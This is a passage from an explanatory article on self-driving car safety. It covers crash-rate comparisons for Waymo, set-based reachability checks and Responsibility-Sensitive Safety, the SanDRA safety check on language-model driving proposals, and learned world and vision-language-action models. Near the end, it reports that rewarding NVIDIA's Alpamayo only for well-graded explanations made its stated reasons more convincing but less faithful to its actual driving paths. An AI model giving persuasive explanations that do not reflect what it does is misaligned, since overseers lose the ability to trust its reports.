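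Insurance claims are another measure, and they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the driverless cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86 and 90 per cent, against people driving the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

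### The insurers' institute checks the numbers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that operators of automated cars had sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or the incident was not really a crash.

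The remaining 736 still included many scrapes that no human driver would have reported. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They kept only 159 crashes, including the "maybes". Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That is 68 per cent fewer, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent. The reduction for all crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though it was based on just two crashes.

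Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead in only two of the two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times. This was 40 per cent below the human rate, but with so few crashes the difference could be due to chance. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reached a similar result by comparing the mix of crashes instead of the rate. This method needs no mileage data, so it can include every operator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

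Both studies depend on descriptions the operators wrote. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions, but its classifications tended to follow the company's framing. Structured data on the point of contact showed that the automated car struck another vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the structured data for the rear-end comparison.

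IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Its files also contain multiple reports of some crashes, and companies can black out the entire description of a crash. Teoh and colleagues want the data to include monthly mileage by place, a single main record for each crash and the injury scale that police already use. They think reading every description by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

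Small differences in how companies fill in the forms can also mislead researchers. Waymo listed "none" as the type of driver for its driverless cars, whereas Cruise listed a remote operator. Jang found that searching the reports from 2021 to 2024 for "none" returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for about 40 per cent of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area. Busy streets have more crashes per mile, so the IIHS benchmark probably understates how often human drivers crash on the streets Waymo uses. Waymo's injury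 crash rate in San Francisco was still 76 per cent lower than the IIHS benchmark.

Speed and time of day are harder to match because nobody has the mileage broken down by either. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human ones. This larger share of crashes on slow streets favours Waymo in any comparison of severity. Waymo also had more of its crashes in the dark, at 41 per cent compared with 27 per cent of human crashes. Waymo notes that human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a benchmark averaged over the whole day may understate Waymo's advantage if its cars do an unusually large share of their driving then.

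Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes depends only partly on a correction for unreported crashes involving human drivers. If 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, dividing the reported number by 0.68 gives the true one. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't include any such correction.

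Empty cars also bias the comparison, because they have fewer people to injure. Jang found at least one injury in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes examined and 66 per cent of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone inside, the share with an injury rose to 44 per cent, which removed about 42 per cent of the gap. Counting crashes in which an airbag went off avoids this bias, because airbags go off in an empty Waymo too. The reduction in those crashes is also 82 per cent.

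Critics also object that the human average includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues say it is legitimate to compare the cars either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive. Calculating a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles people drive in that state, which nobody records. If such drivers crashed half as often as the average, Waymo's 68 per cent advantage in the IIHS study would shrink to 36 per cent, and its 95 per cent advantage in serious injuries to about 90 per cent.

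Simulation can make up for the missing mileage. In 2022 Waymo reported that, in simulations of real fatal crashes, its software would have prevented 75 per cent and NIEON, a model of an attentive driver, 62.5 per cent. So, at least in Waymo's own test, the software beat an attentive driver by much less than it beats the average one.

Deaths are still too rare to compare. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over the 222 billion miles in the IIHS study, or about 1.1 times for every 50 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six. Even if Waymo had only two over that distance, the result would not be conclusive, because a fleet at the human rate would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time.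 Waymo agrees that it has driven too little to publish a separate figure for deaths, and researchers at RAND calculated in 2016 that proving a low death rate could take hundreds of millions of miles or far more.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier quotes two opposing views that both compare driverless cars to a drug on trial. A neurosurgeon argues that the benefits are now so striking that doctors would stop the trial and give everyone the treatment. An author of a book on driving intelligence argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths and injuries. But doctors judge a drug by comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't, so a count of people harmed by driverless cars doesn't settle the matter on its own.

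### Tesla and the other operators

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a comparable crash rate for its driverless taxis. The IIHS data end before the service began, and IIHS says that Waymo is the only company to publish its driverless mileage voluntarily. Any early rate would also look better because employees rode in the cars at first.

Most federal crash reports about driver assistance concern Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to greater risk per mile. Tesla publishes its own favourable figures for Full Self-Driving, but they measure the software and the person supervising it together, so they can't show how either would perform alone.

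IIHS had data on 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but without mileage it could not calculate a crash rate. The researchers judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in nine of the 41 crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. These numbers are too small to establish a real difference.

### Crash totals and unusual situations

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars mishandled many of the challenging situations people face. Its examples are a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car and a driver who runs a red light. Both are dangerous, but they are hardly unusual for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week and encounters them regularly.

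A driving system never drinks, texts or falls asleep, so it could have fewer crashes overall even if it handled unusual situations worse than people do. The types of crash that Waymo's cars avoid fit this explanation. They have almost eliminated single-vehicle crashes and seldom hit the car in front, and human drivers often have these crashes because they are speeding, impaired or not looking.

Waymo's overall injury crash rate limits how much worse than people its cars can be in unusual situations. Its cars have 18 per cent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. If *s* is the share of human injury crashes that happen in unusual situations, Waymo's rate in those situations can be at most 0.18/*s* times the human rate, even if all its injury crashes happened there. If *s* is 2 per cent, Waymo's rate could be up to nine times the human rate. If *s* is 10 per cent, it could be up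 to 1.8 times the human rate, and if *s* is above 18 per cent, it must be lower than the human rate.

For serious injuries the limit is about 0.05/*s*, or 2.6 times the human rate when *s* is 2 per cent. Because this estimate rests on only three crashes, the true limit could be almost three times higher. The actual figures must be well below these limits, because many of Waymo's crashes happened in ordinary traffic. Nobody knows *s*, since police record the weather and the light on their forms but not whether the driver had seen a similar scene before.

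A 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, summarised by Jang, comes closest to testing how crash risk varies by condition. They matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated group was less likely to crash in most conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely when turning. The study mixed supervised and driverless vehicles, so the result may not apply to today's driverless taxis. It does show that a group of vehicles can be less likely to crash in most conditions but much more likely to crash in a few.

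Crash totals also leave out most of the failures that led to recalls. The 11 entries into closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026 caused no collisions, and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets anyway. A car that passes a school bus or blocks a junction isn't counted unless there is a crash.

Waymo also keeps its cars out of some of the worst conditions. It suspended service in four cities during the storms of May 2026, but people there could still drive, and any crashes they had count towards the human rate. Waymo's cars can also get help from a remote assistant while on the road. Waymo's crash figures therefore measure the whole service, including its staff and its decisions about when not to drive, and the software alone might do worse.

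## Calculating every lawful movement of other road users

A good crash record doesn't show how a car will handle a scene that nobody has recorded. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) proposes a safeguard that doesn't depend on recorded scenes, called set-based prediction. While the car drives, a checking module calculates every position that other road users could reach in the next few seconds, and the car follows only paths that avoid all of them. Physics limits how far a bicycle can travel in two seconds, even if the cyclist does something that no cyclist in the training data did.

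Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, explain that the check has to happen on the road because there are too many situations to verify in advance, even if engineers group similar ones together. The module therefore checks each path just before the car follows it, however the driving software produced it. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the module works with all standard motion control programs, so a company could keep a learned planner and have the module block any path that fails the check.

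### Legal safety

No car can guarantee that nobody will hit it. On a motorway with traffic on all sides, a car in the middle lane cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. Althoff's group therefore aims for legal safety, which means that a car never causes a collision as long as others follow the assumed rules. If every road user met this standard, there would be no collisions.

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, expect some people to object that nobody can confine road users to acceptable behaviour. They answer that a guarantee that assumes lawful behaviour is better than none, and that most methods based on probabilities provide none. Set-based prediction uses no probabilities and includes every movement that the assumed limits and rules allow, however unlikely.

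### From measurements to a set of positions

The module starts with the position, speed and heading of each road user, and treats each measurement as a range. A cyclist might be 17.8 to 18.2 metres ahead, moving at 3.8 to 4.2 metres per second.

Koschi and Althoff also account for physical limits. By default, they assume that a motor vehicle can accelerate or brake at up to 8 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. Above 7 metres per second, engine power limits acceleration further, so a car travelling at 14 metres per second can accelerate at most at 4 m/s².

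If tyre grip is the only limit assumed on a vehicle's movement, the set of positions it could reach is very large. After *t* seconds, a vehicle that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction could be up to 4*t*² metres from where it would have been at constant velocity. That is 4 metres after one second and 36 metres after three, enough to cover every lane of most roads.

Traffic rules make the sets smaller. Koschi and Althoff took their rules from the 1968 international convention on road traffic. They assume that drivers don't reverse, leave the road or use lanes meant for oncoming traffic. They also assume that drivers exceed the speed limit by at most 20 per cent, give way to anyone with priority, and keep a safe distance when following the car or merging in front of it. The user can adjust these assumptions or switch them off.

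For each group of limits, the module calculates a simple set containing every movement that those limits allow, and then keeps only the area that all the sets share. A movement that obeys every limit lies in every set, so it also lies in the shared area. If engineers forget a rule, the final set is larger than necessary, which leaves the car less room but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The vehicle models are deliberately crude to speed up the calculation. They can move in ways that real vehicles cannot, which makes the sets slightly too big but doesn't weaken the guarantee either. Each set also covers a whole interval, such as a quarter of a second, so that the module doesn't miss collisions between two calculated moments.

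The module also calculates sets for people and vehicles that the sensors cannot see. It adds an imagined road user, or phantom, wherever a lane, cycle path or pavement crosses the edge of the visible area and the phantom's route could affect the car. A phantom car may arrive at up to 120 per cent of the speed limit. In a simulated city junction where two vehicles and a cyclist blocked part of the view, the module created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles.

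### Checking a path

In November 2018 the group tested the check in a car park, with an automated BMW travelling at 2 m/s. The module calculated movements 1.6 seconds ahead, assuming that a pedestrian could accelerate at 2 m/s² to a top speed of 2 m/s.

A standing pedestrian needs one second to reach that speed and covers 1 metre while doing so. The remaining 0.6 seconds add 1.2 metres, so after 1.6 seconds the pedestrian can be at most 2.2 metres away, in any direction. Suppose the pedestrian's body extends 0.25 metres from its centre and the measured position may be wrong by 0.2 metres. A path then passes if no part of the car comes within 2.65 metres of the measured position. The module can allow a shorter distance at the start of the path. In the first 0.8 seconds the pedestrian can cover only 0.64 metres, so the car needs to stay only 1.09 metres away.

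On each candidate path, the car first drives as its software planned, then brakes to a standstill within the 1.6 seconds. The car starts to follow the path only if the whole path passes. It keeps the braking part in reserve as its emergency manoeuvre, so it never has to find one at the last moment. Meanwhile the module checks the next candidate. If that one fails, the car stays on the path that passed and stops. In the car park, a pedestrian blocked the way, no new path passed and the BMW stopped. It drove on after the pedestrian walked away a few seconds later.

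Stopping is a safe way to end a manoeuvre in a car park, but less safe in a motorway lane. There, the checked path can instead end with the car following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance.

### Four drives near Munich

In the larger trial, on the afternoon of March 13, 2019, Koschi and Althoff ran the module in a BMW 7 series on four drives along a 17-kilometre route between two BMW sites in and near Munich. The roads were urban and rural, with speed limits from 30 to 100 kilometres per hour. Over 29,818 planning steps, the module made predictions for an average of 5.5 detected road users and 7.1 phantoms at a time.

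A prediction cycle took 9.86 milliseconds on average when the module predicted two seconds ahead. Some cycles took much longer, mostly because other software was using the same processor. A system that replans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for each round, so the calculation is fast enough for normal use.

The module did not control the car on these drives, as the authorities had not yet approved that, so the group planned the car's paths afterwards from the recorded data. It found collision-free paths in all but a few situations. In one of the exceptions, the module lacked right-of-way information for a junction, so the lawful movements it calculated for an oncoming vehicle extended across the car's lane.

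This was good evidence that the calculation works in real traffic, but weaker evidence about how a car would drive with it, because other drivers could not react to paths the car never took. The module also assumed a clear view over a rectangle extending 100 metres lengthways and 60 metres sideways, so the drives didn't test how it handles people hidden behind parked vehicles.

Christian Pek and three colleagues, including Althoff, reported simulations of the combined system in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. They built a virtual test environment from data recorded on drives in Munich. According to Althoff's summary for TUM, the predictions were correct, and the module prevented accidents and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies without making it drive worse. Simulation let the group test a car that acted on its own plans, but the traffic was based on a single city.

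### When people break the assumptions

In earlier comparisons with recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, every movement stayed within the predicted sets. Road users on the Munich drives broke some of the assumptions quite often.

| Assumption | Default limit | Share of sightings that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles: acceleration and braking | 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Motor vehicles: speed | 120% of the speed limit | 0.21% |
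| Motor vehicles: area | Permitted lanes | 2.27% |
| Pedestrians: acceleration | 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Pedestrians: speed | 2 m/s | 5.83% |
| Cyclists: acceleration and braking | 3.5 m/s² | 0.59% |
| Cyclists: speed | 12 m/s | 0.27% |
| Cyclists: area | Permitted lanes and paths | 31.07% |

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the violations to imprecise measurements or an incomplete model of the surroundings. In one example, the model had no lane or path where a cyclist was riding, so the module treated the cyclist as outside the permitted area. Gaps like this probably explain much of the 31 per cent. In other cases, road users did exceed the limits. The pedestrian limit is two metres per second, a brisk walking pace, so anyone who runs exceeds it.

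When the module detects a violation, it relaxes the assumption for that road user. It raises the maximum speed it assumes for a pedestrian moving at 3 metres per second, and it stops assuming that a cyclist outside the mapped area will stay on the road. Their sets of possible movements grow and the car becomes more cautious, so the main effect of the high figure for cyclists was to leave the car less room to move.

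The danger is greater when somebody first breaks an assumption close to the car. A child who accelerates at 4 m/s² to 4 m/s covers 4.4 metres in 1.6 seconds, twice as far as the car park settings allowed. If the child was hidden behind a parked SUV, as in the Santa Monica collision, the module could not have raised the limit beforehand. The guarantee then no longer holds, although the car can still brake to reduce the impact.

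### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, reached a similar guarantee with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that sets rules for the car's own behaviour. They worked at Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance technology to carmakers. They had little faith in test mileage as proof of safety because, by their estimate, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars cause a death less than once in a billion hours, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software.

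Their model turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where visibility is poor, and it must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then express the rules as mathematics. For the first rule, they consider a front car that brakes hard and a rear car that speeds up during its response time and then brakes gently. The rear car needs to keep at least this distance:

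*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's. The rear car's response time is *ρ*, and *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

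Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, a two-second gap. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. If instead the front car could stop instantly, the distance would rise to 65.4 metres, because the rear car would have to treat the moving car ahead as if it were parked. The distance therefore depends on choices about what drivers may reasonably expect of each other, even if the guarantee is mathematical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to make those choices.

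When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder once its response time has passed, and keep doing so until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that starts with a safe gap and always responds this way never runs into the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step, to prove this for movement along a lane.

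Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and Althoff's set-based prediction both leave out behaviour for which the other driver would be solely responsible, as *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains. Mobileye's model uses safe distances for particular driving situations, so it is easy to compute and to explain after a crash. Set-based prediction draws areas on the actual road, so it can handle an oddly shaped junction without a special formula.

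### Errors in perception

A set-based check should help most when the car has detected all other road users but wrongly predicted what they will do. In June 2022, a Cruise car stopped in the middle of a left turn after predicting that an oncoming car would turn. A set-based check would also have included the oncoming car driving straight on, if the map allowed it, and would have rejected a turn that left the Cruise car stopped in its path.

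The guarantee is of little use if the car has not detected the other road user. Koschi and Althoff define the visible area as one in which the car is guaranteed to detect every road user, and their method also requires strict bounds on measurement errors. A neural network usually provides neither guaranteed detection nor strict error bounds. If it misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, the module does not calculate that person's possible movements and may approve a path straight through them.

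Wrong labels can also mislead the module. If the software takes someone on an electric scooter for a pedestrian, the module at first assumes a top speed far below the scooter's. Cummings's worry about new kinds of vehicle therefore still applies, but to the earlier step of labelling road users. Engineers could give every unidentified moving object the widest limits, but this would make the car more cautious.

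Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting each object with at least two independent sensing systems. If each system misses an object once in 10,000 encounters and their errors are unrelated, both miss it only once in 100 million. By their calculation, a company could then validate its sensing with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. But errors are more likely to coincide in unusual situations. Heavy spray can affect cameras and lidar together, and two networks trained on similar recordings may both fail to recognise an overturned trailer.

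### Making the sets less cautious

A car that allows for every possible movement may have no safe path left. Suppose a pedestrian could emerge from behind a parked van one metre to the side of the car's path. The car takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the pedestrian can move at 2 metres per second, the car has to approach at no more than 3.2 metres per second (7 miles per hour) to stop before the pedestrian is in front of it. If the pedestrian can run at 4 metres per second, the limit falls to less than 3 miles per hour. Few cities would tolerate a taxi that passed every parked van that slowly. Koschi and Althoff limit the problem by having phantom pedestrians appear only from pavements, crossings and any other places that the user adds.

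Another approach is to learn how cautious to be about each driver. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) began by assuming that other drivers would hardly accelerate or brake. Whenever a driver exceeded these limits, the system widened them for that driver. The car always kept a contingency path that avoided every position other drivers could reach within their limits, so its main path could be more efficient.

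The researchers simulated a driver cutting in on a busy highway, in 33 runs with slightly different gaps.

| Assumption about other drivers | Runs with a collision | Mean speed | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predicted path each | 27% | 19.9 m/s | 0.3 m |
| Worst case, up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 15.8 m/s | 6.5 m |
| Limits learned from behaviour | 0% | 19.3 m/s | 1.5 m |

The learned sets recovered most of the lost speed without a collision, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the behaviour learned so far. If a driver has cruised steadily for a minute, the learned set is still small just before the first swerve, so the method protects least against sudden changes in behaviour. The physical tests were also limited to two model cars at one-tenth scale.

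*Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) describes a related method that estimates the sets from observations alone. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, reduce computing time by calculating only how far a vehicle could move in the relevant direction, such as towards the car. This takes about a third of the time needed to calculate the full set. In their tests, the result fell up to 4.8 per cent short of the full set, so a planner that needs a strict guarantee would have to add a margin.

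### Checking a language model's proposals

In *SANDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) also used the check to supervise a large language model that can reason about a scene. Their system, SanDRA, describes the scene in words and prompts the model for three actions in order of preference, each combining a change of speed with a choice of lane. It then translates each action into a logical formula. For example, "Move to the right lane" becomes a requirement that the car eventually be in that lane and remain there.

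SanDRA then calculates all the states the car could reach while carrying out the action and avoiding the predicted positions of other road users. If there is any point in the next few seconds when no such state exists, SanDRA rejects the action as unsafe. If it rejects all three actions, the car follows an emergency path.

In one simulated example, a car was approaching traffic lights in a German town, and its user had asked it to drive faster. The first suggestion from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was to accelerate into the right lane. The second was to move there at a steady speed, and the third was to slow down and stay in lane. SanDRA rejected the first two because they would have led to a collision, and accepted the third.

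Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model drives, in three kinds of simulated highway traffic. DiLu completed 93, 53 and 77 per cent of its runs without a collision, while SanDRA with set-based prediction completed all of its runs. When the researchers used only the most likely path of each vehicle and left out the traffic rules, SanDRA's success rate fell to between 73 and 83 per cent. Each version had 30 runs of about six seconds in each kind of traffic, a total of nine minutes of driving per version, so the results are weak evidence about rare events.

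Three formal traffic rules, on safe distance, needless hard braking and the speed limit, made the car much more hesitant. In the lightest traffic, they cut the average distance it travelled from 114 to 86 metres and raised the share of time spent on emergency actions from 4 to 26 per cent. Lin and colleagues explain that most simulations started with the car too close to the vehicle in front, so it had to brake first to create a legal gap.

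GPT-4o took an average of 5.6 seconds to answer, and a car at 30 miles per hour would travel 75 metres in that time. A smaller model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds. The safety check added only about 0.03 seconds, so a company could replace the language model with a faster or better one and keep the check.

### A rolling police roadblock

The police traffic break on Interstate 280 posed a different problem, because the Waymo had to recognize that it should not pass even if there was room. If it had carried Althoff's module and its planner had proposed driving through a gap beside a patrol car, the module would have calculated where the patrol car could go in the next few seconds and rejected any path that crossed that area. This could have prevented a collision.

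The module assumes that a driver who merges in front of the car leaves a safe distance. An officer who swerves across to block the car deliberately breaks that assumption, so the module might approve a path that the officer is about to close. If the gap were wide enough for the car to get past without hitting anyone, approving the path would be correct by the module's own standard. The method has no rule against passing a rolling roadblock unless engineers write one. Similarly, at a coned-off lane, the module can classify the empty space between two cones as safe to drive through.

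Engineers can add such rules. *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), a tutorial by Althoff and colleagues, explains how to make automated vehicles comply with traffic law written as formulas. One rule might require a car to stay behind any police vehicle that has its lights flashing and has crossed more than one lane in the past ten seconds. The module would then reject every path past the police vehicle, without any retraining. But engineers would have to think of the rule first, and the car would still have to recognise the police vehicle, its lights and its weaving.

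Letting written rules override the car's other decisions could have helped with the school buses in autumn 2025. Waymo's cars were stopping correctly until another rule made them move out of the way. A separate module enforcing the rule to stay stopped would have rejected every path past the bus. Rules within the module can also conflict. In the German example, even slowing down in lane became unacceptable once Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules, because the car could not restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. SanDRA had to make an emergency stop instead.

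Written rules can also block the right action when an officer overrules them. If an officer waves a car through a red light, a module that enforces red lights will reject that path unless it has an exception for officers and the car recognises the officer's signal. An officer can also make the module's assumptions about other road users false. When the car has a green light, the module's calculations assume that cross traffic will wait. If an officer is waving that traffic through, the car may drive into the junction, even though every human driver there is obeying the law.

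## Learned models that predict and reason

A written rule about rolling roadblocks helps only if an engineer thought of it beforehand. Many machine-learning researchers would rather give the car general knowledge, learned from far more text, images and video than any fleet could record. A system with some knowledge of floods, elephants and traffic police might respond sensibly the first time it encounters one. Researchers are pursuing this idea with world models, which predict how a scene will develop, including in response to the car's actions. They are also building vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce reasoning in words along with a path for the car.

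### Generating situations the fleet has never met

Developers train a world model mainly on video. The network receives a few seconds of a recording, together with the car's steering and speed, and predicts the images that come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with what the camera recorded and adjusts the network. To predict well, the network has to learn regularities, for example that a van is still there after a bus hides it. Because the car's actions are part of the input, a developer can change them and see how the prediction changes.

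Waymo announced its world model on February 6, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Most simulation models in the industry, by contrast, are trained only on their makers' own driving data, according to Waymo (2026). The company trained its version further to generate lidar data as well as camera images.

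An engineer can control the simulation by typing a description of a scene, rearranging the road users and traffic signals, or changing what the car does. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur and a broken-down truck blocking the road. The model can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there.

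Simulated data is attractive because little of what fleets record is useful. Tech Brew reports that Motional, another robotaxi company, finds less than 1 per cent of its cars' data helpful. From one recording of a child running out between parked cars, engineers could generate thousands of variants for training and keep others for testing. They can also replay a drive in which the car gave way, and see whether it could safely have gone first. Simulators that build a 3D copy of a recorded street struggle with such changes, because the image degrades when the simulated car goes where the original cameras had no view.

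Waymo says the model lets it explore situations that its fleet never observed, but engineers still have to think of those situations. They can easily ask the model to simulate an elephant, yet many of the failures in Waymo's recall reports involved familiar things, such as cones and school buses, in circumstances that its testing had evidently missed.

Generated data may also contain errors that are hard to notice. Waymo presumably has no lidar recordings of a tornado, so the model has to extrapolate from ordinary weather. If the result is unrealistic, software trained on it may learn the wrong lesson and then pass a simulated test that has the same fault. Simulated people may behave unrealistically too. In a rolling roadblock, an officer may swerve to stop a car that tries to pass. A world model trained on few such cases might generate a patrol car that drives on, and the software would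 learn that passing works. Waymo could check for such errors by withholding recordings of some kind of event, generating similar scenes and comparing the two. Its announcement includes examples but no such measurements.

One of the examples was a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. Ten weeks later, a Waymo car drove into the flooded road in San Antonio. The car had detected the water, so the fault may have had nothing to do with simulation, but the ability to simulate a flood evidently did not ensure that the cars could handle one.

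### Imagining outcomes while driving

A car could also use a world model on the road to compare its options. A fixed forecast of what other people will do works badly when their behaviour depends on what the car does. A driver in the next lane may leave no gap until the car starts to merge, so a planner using a fixed forecast could wait a long time. A world model could predict the scene once with the car merging and once with it holding back, and the planner could choose the action with the better predicted outcome.

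The main obstacle is computing time. A planner that compares 20 five-second paths at ten images per second needs 1,000 images per camera. If the car replans ten times a second, it needs 10,000 images per camera every second. Errors also build up, because the model predicts each new image partly from images it has just generated. Waymo says longer simulations are harder to compute and to keep stable. Developers can reduce the computation by predicting a compressed description of the scene instead of finished images.

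*SimWAM* (2026) describes a driving system built on Wan2.2-5B, an existing video-generation model, with a much smaller network attached to produce the car's path. The hope is that a model that can continue a video has already learned much about how people and vehicles move. The developers first trained the system to imitate recorded drives, using only the front camera. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and training favours the ones that score well.

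### How Alpamayo reasons and drives

The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a series of vision-language-action models called Alpamayo, which other companies can adapt for their own vehicles. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains how an early version works. The model receives images from two front cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It first writes a sentence or two, saying, for example, that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. A second network then uses the images, the motion record and those words to produce a path for the next six seconds, starting from random numbers and refining them in a few steps. Different starting numbers can lead to different sensible paths, such as passing a van or waiting behind it.

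NVIDIA took a model that could already answer questions about images and the physical world and trained it to produce paths, using 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. The model then learned to explain decisions by training on 700,000 video segments with written reasons.

NVIDIA designed the labelling to separate causes from coincidences. Annotators first watched two seconds of video and marked whatever might affect the driving, such as a stopped car or a pedestrian about to cross. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and explained it using the factors they had already marked. This stopped them from citing a cause that the driver could not yet have seen. Earlier datasets often contained explanations such as "sunny weather", which would fit almost any decision. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the explanations, and AI models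 such as GPT-5 produced the rest.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. Another AI model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference, and a simple program checked whether the path matched the explanation. A safety reward penalised dangerous or implausible paths. NVIDIA added these rewards one at a time:

| Rewards | Grade for explanation | Explanation matches path | Average path error | Close encounters |
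|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Explanation only | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Explanation and match | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Explanation, match and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded its model only for good explanations, the explanations became more convincing but matched the model's path less often. This supports the objection that a model's stated reasons may not be the cause of its actions. Adding a reward for matching helped a great deal, but in about one case in six the explanation still disagreed with the path or was too unclear for the program to check.

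### The gain on hard cases, and the delay

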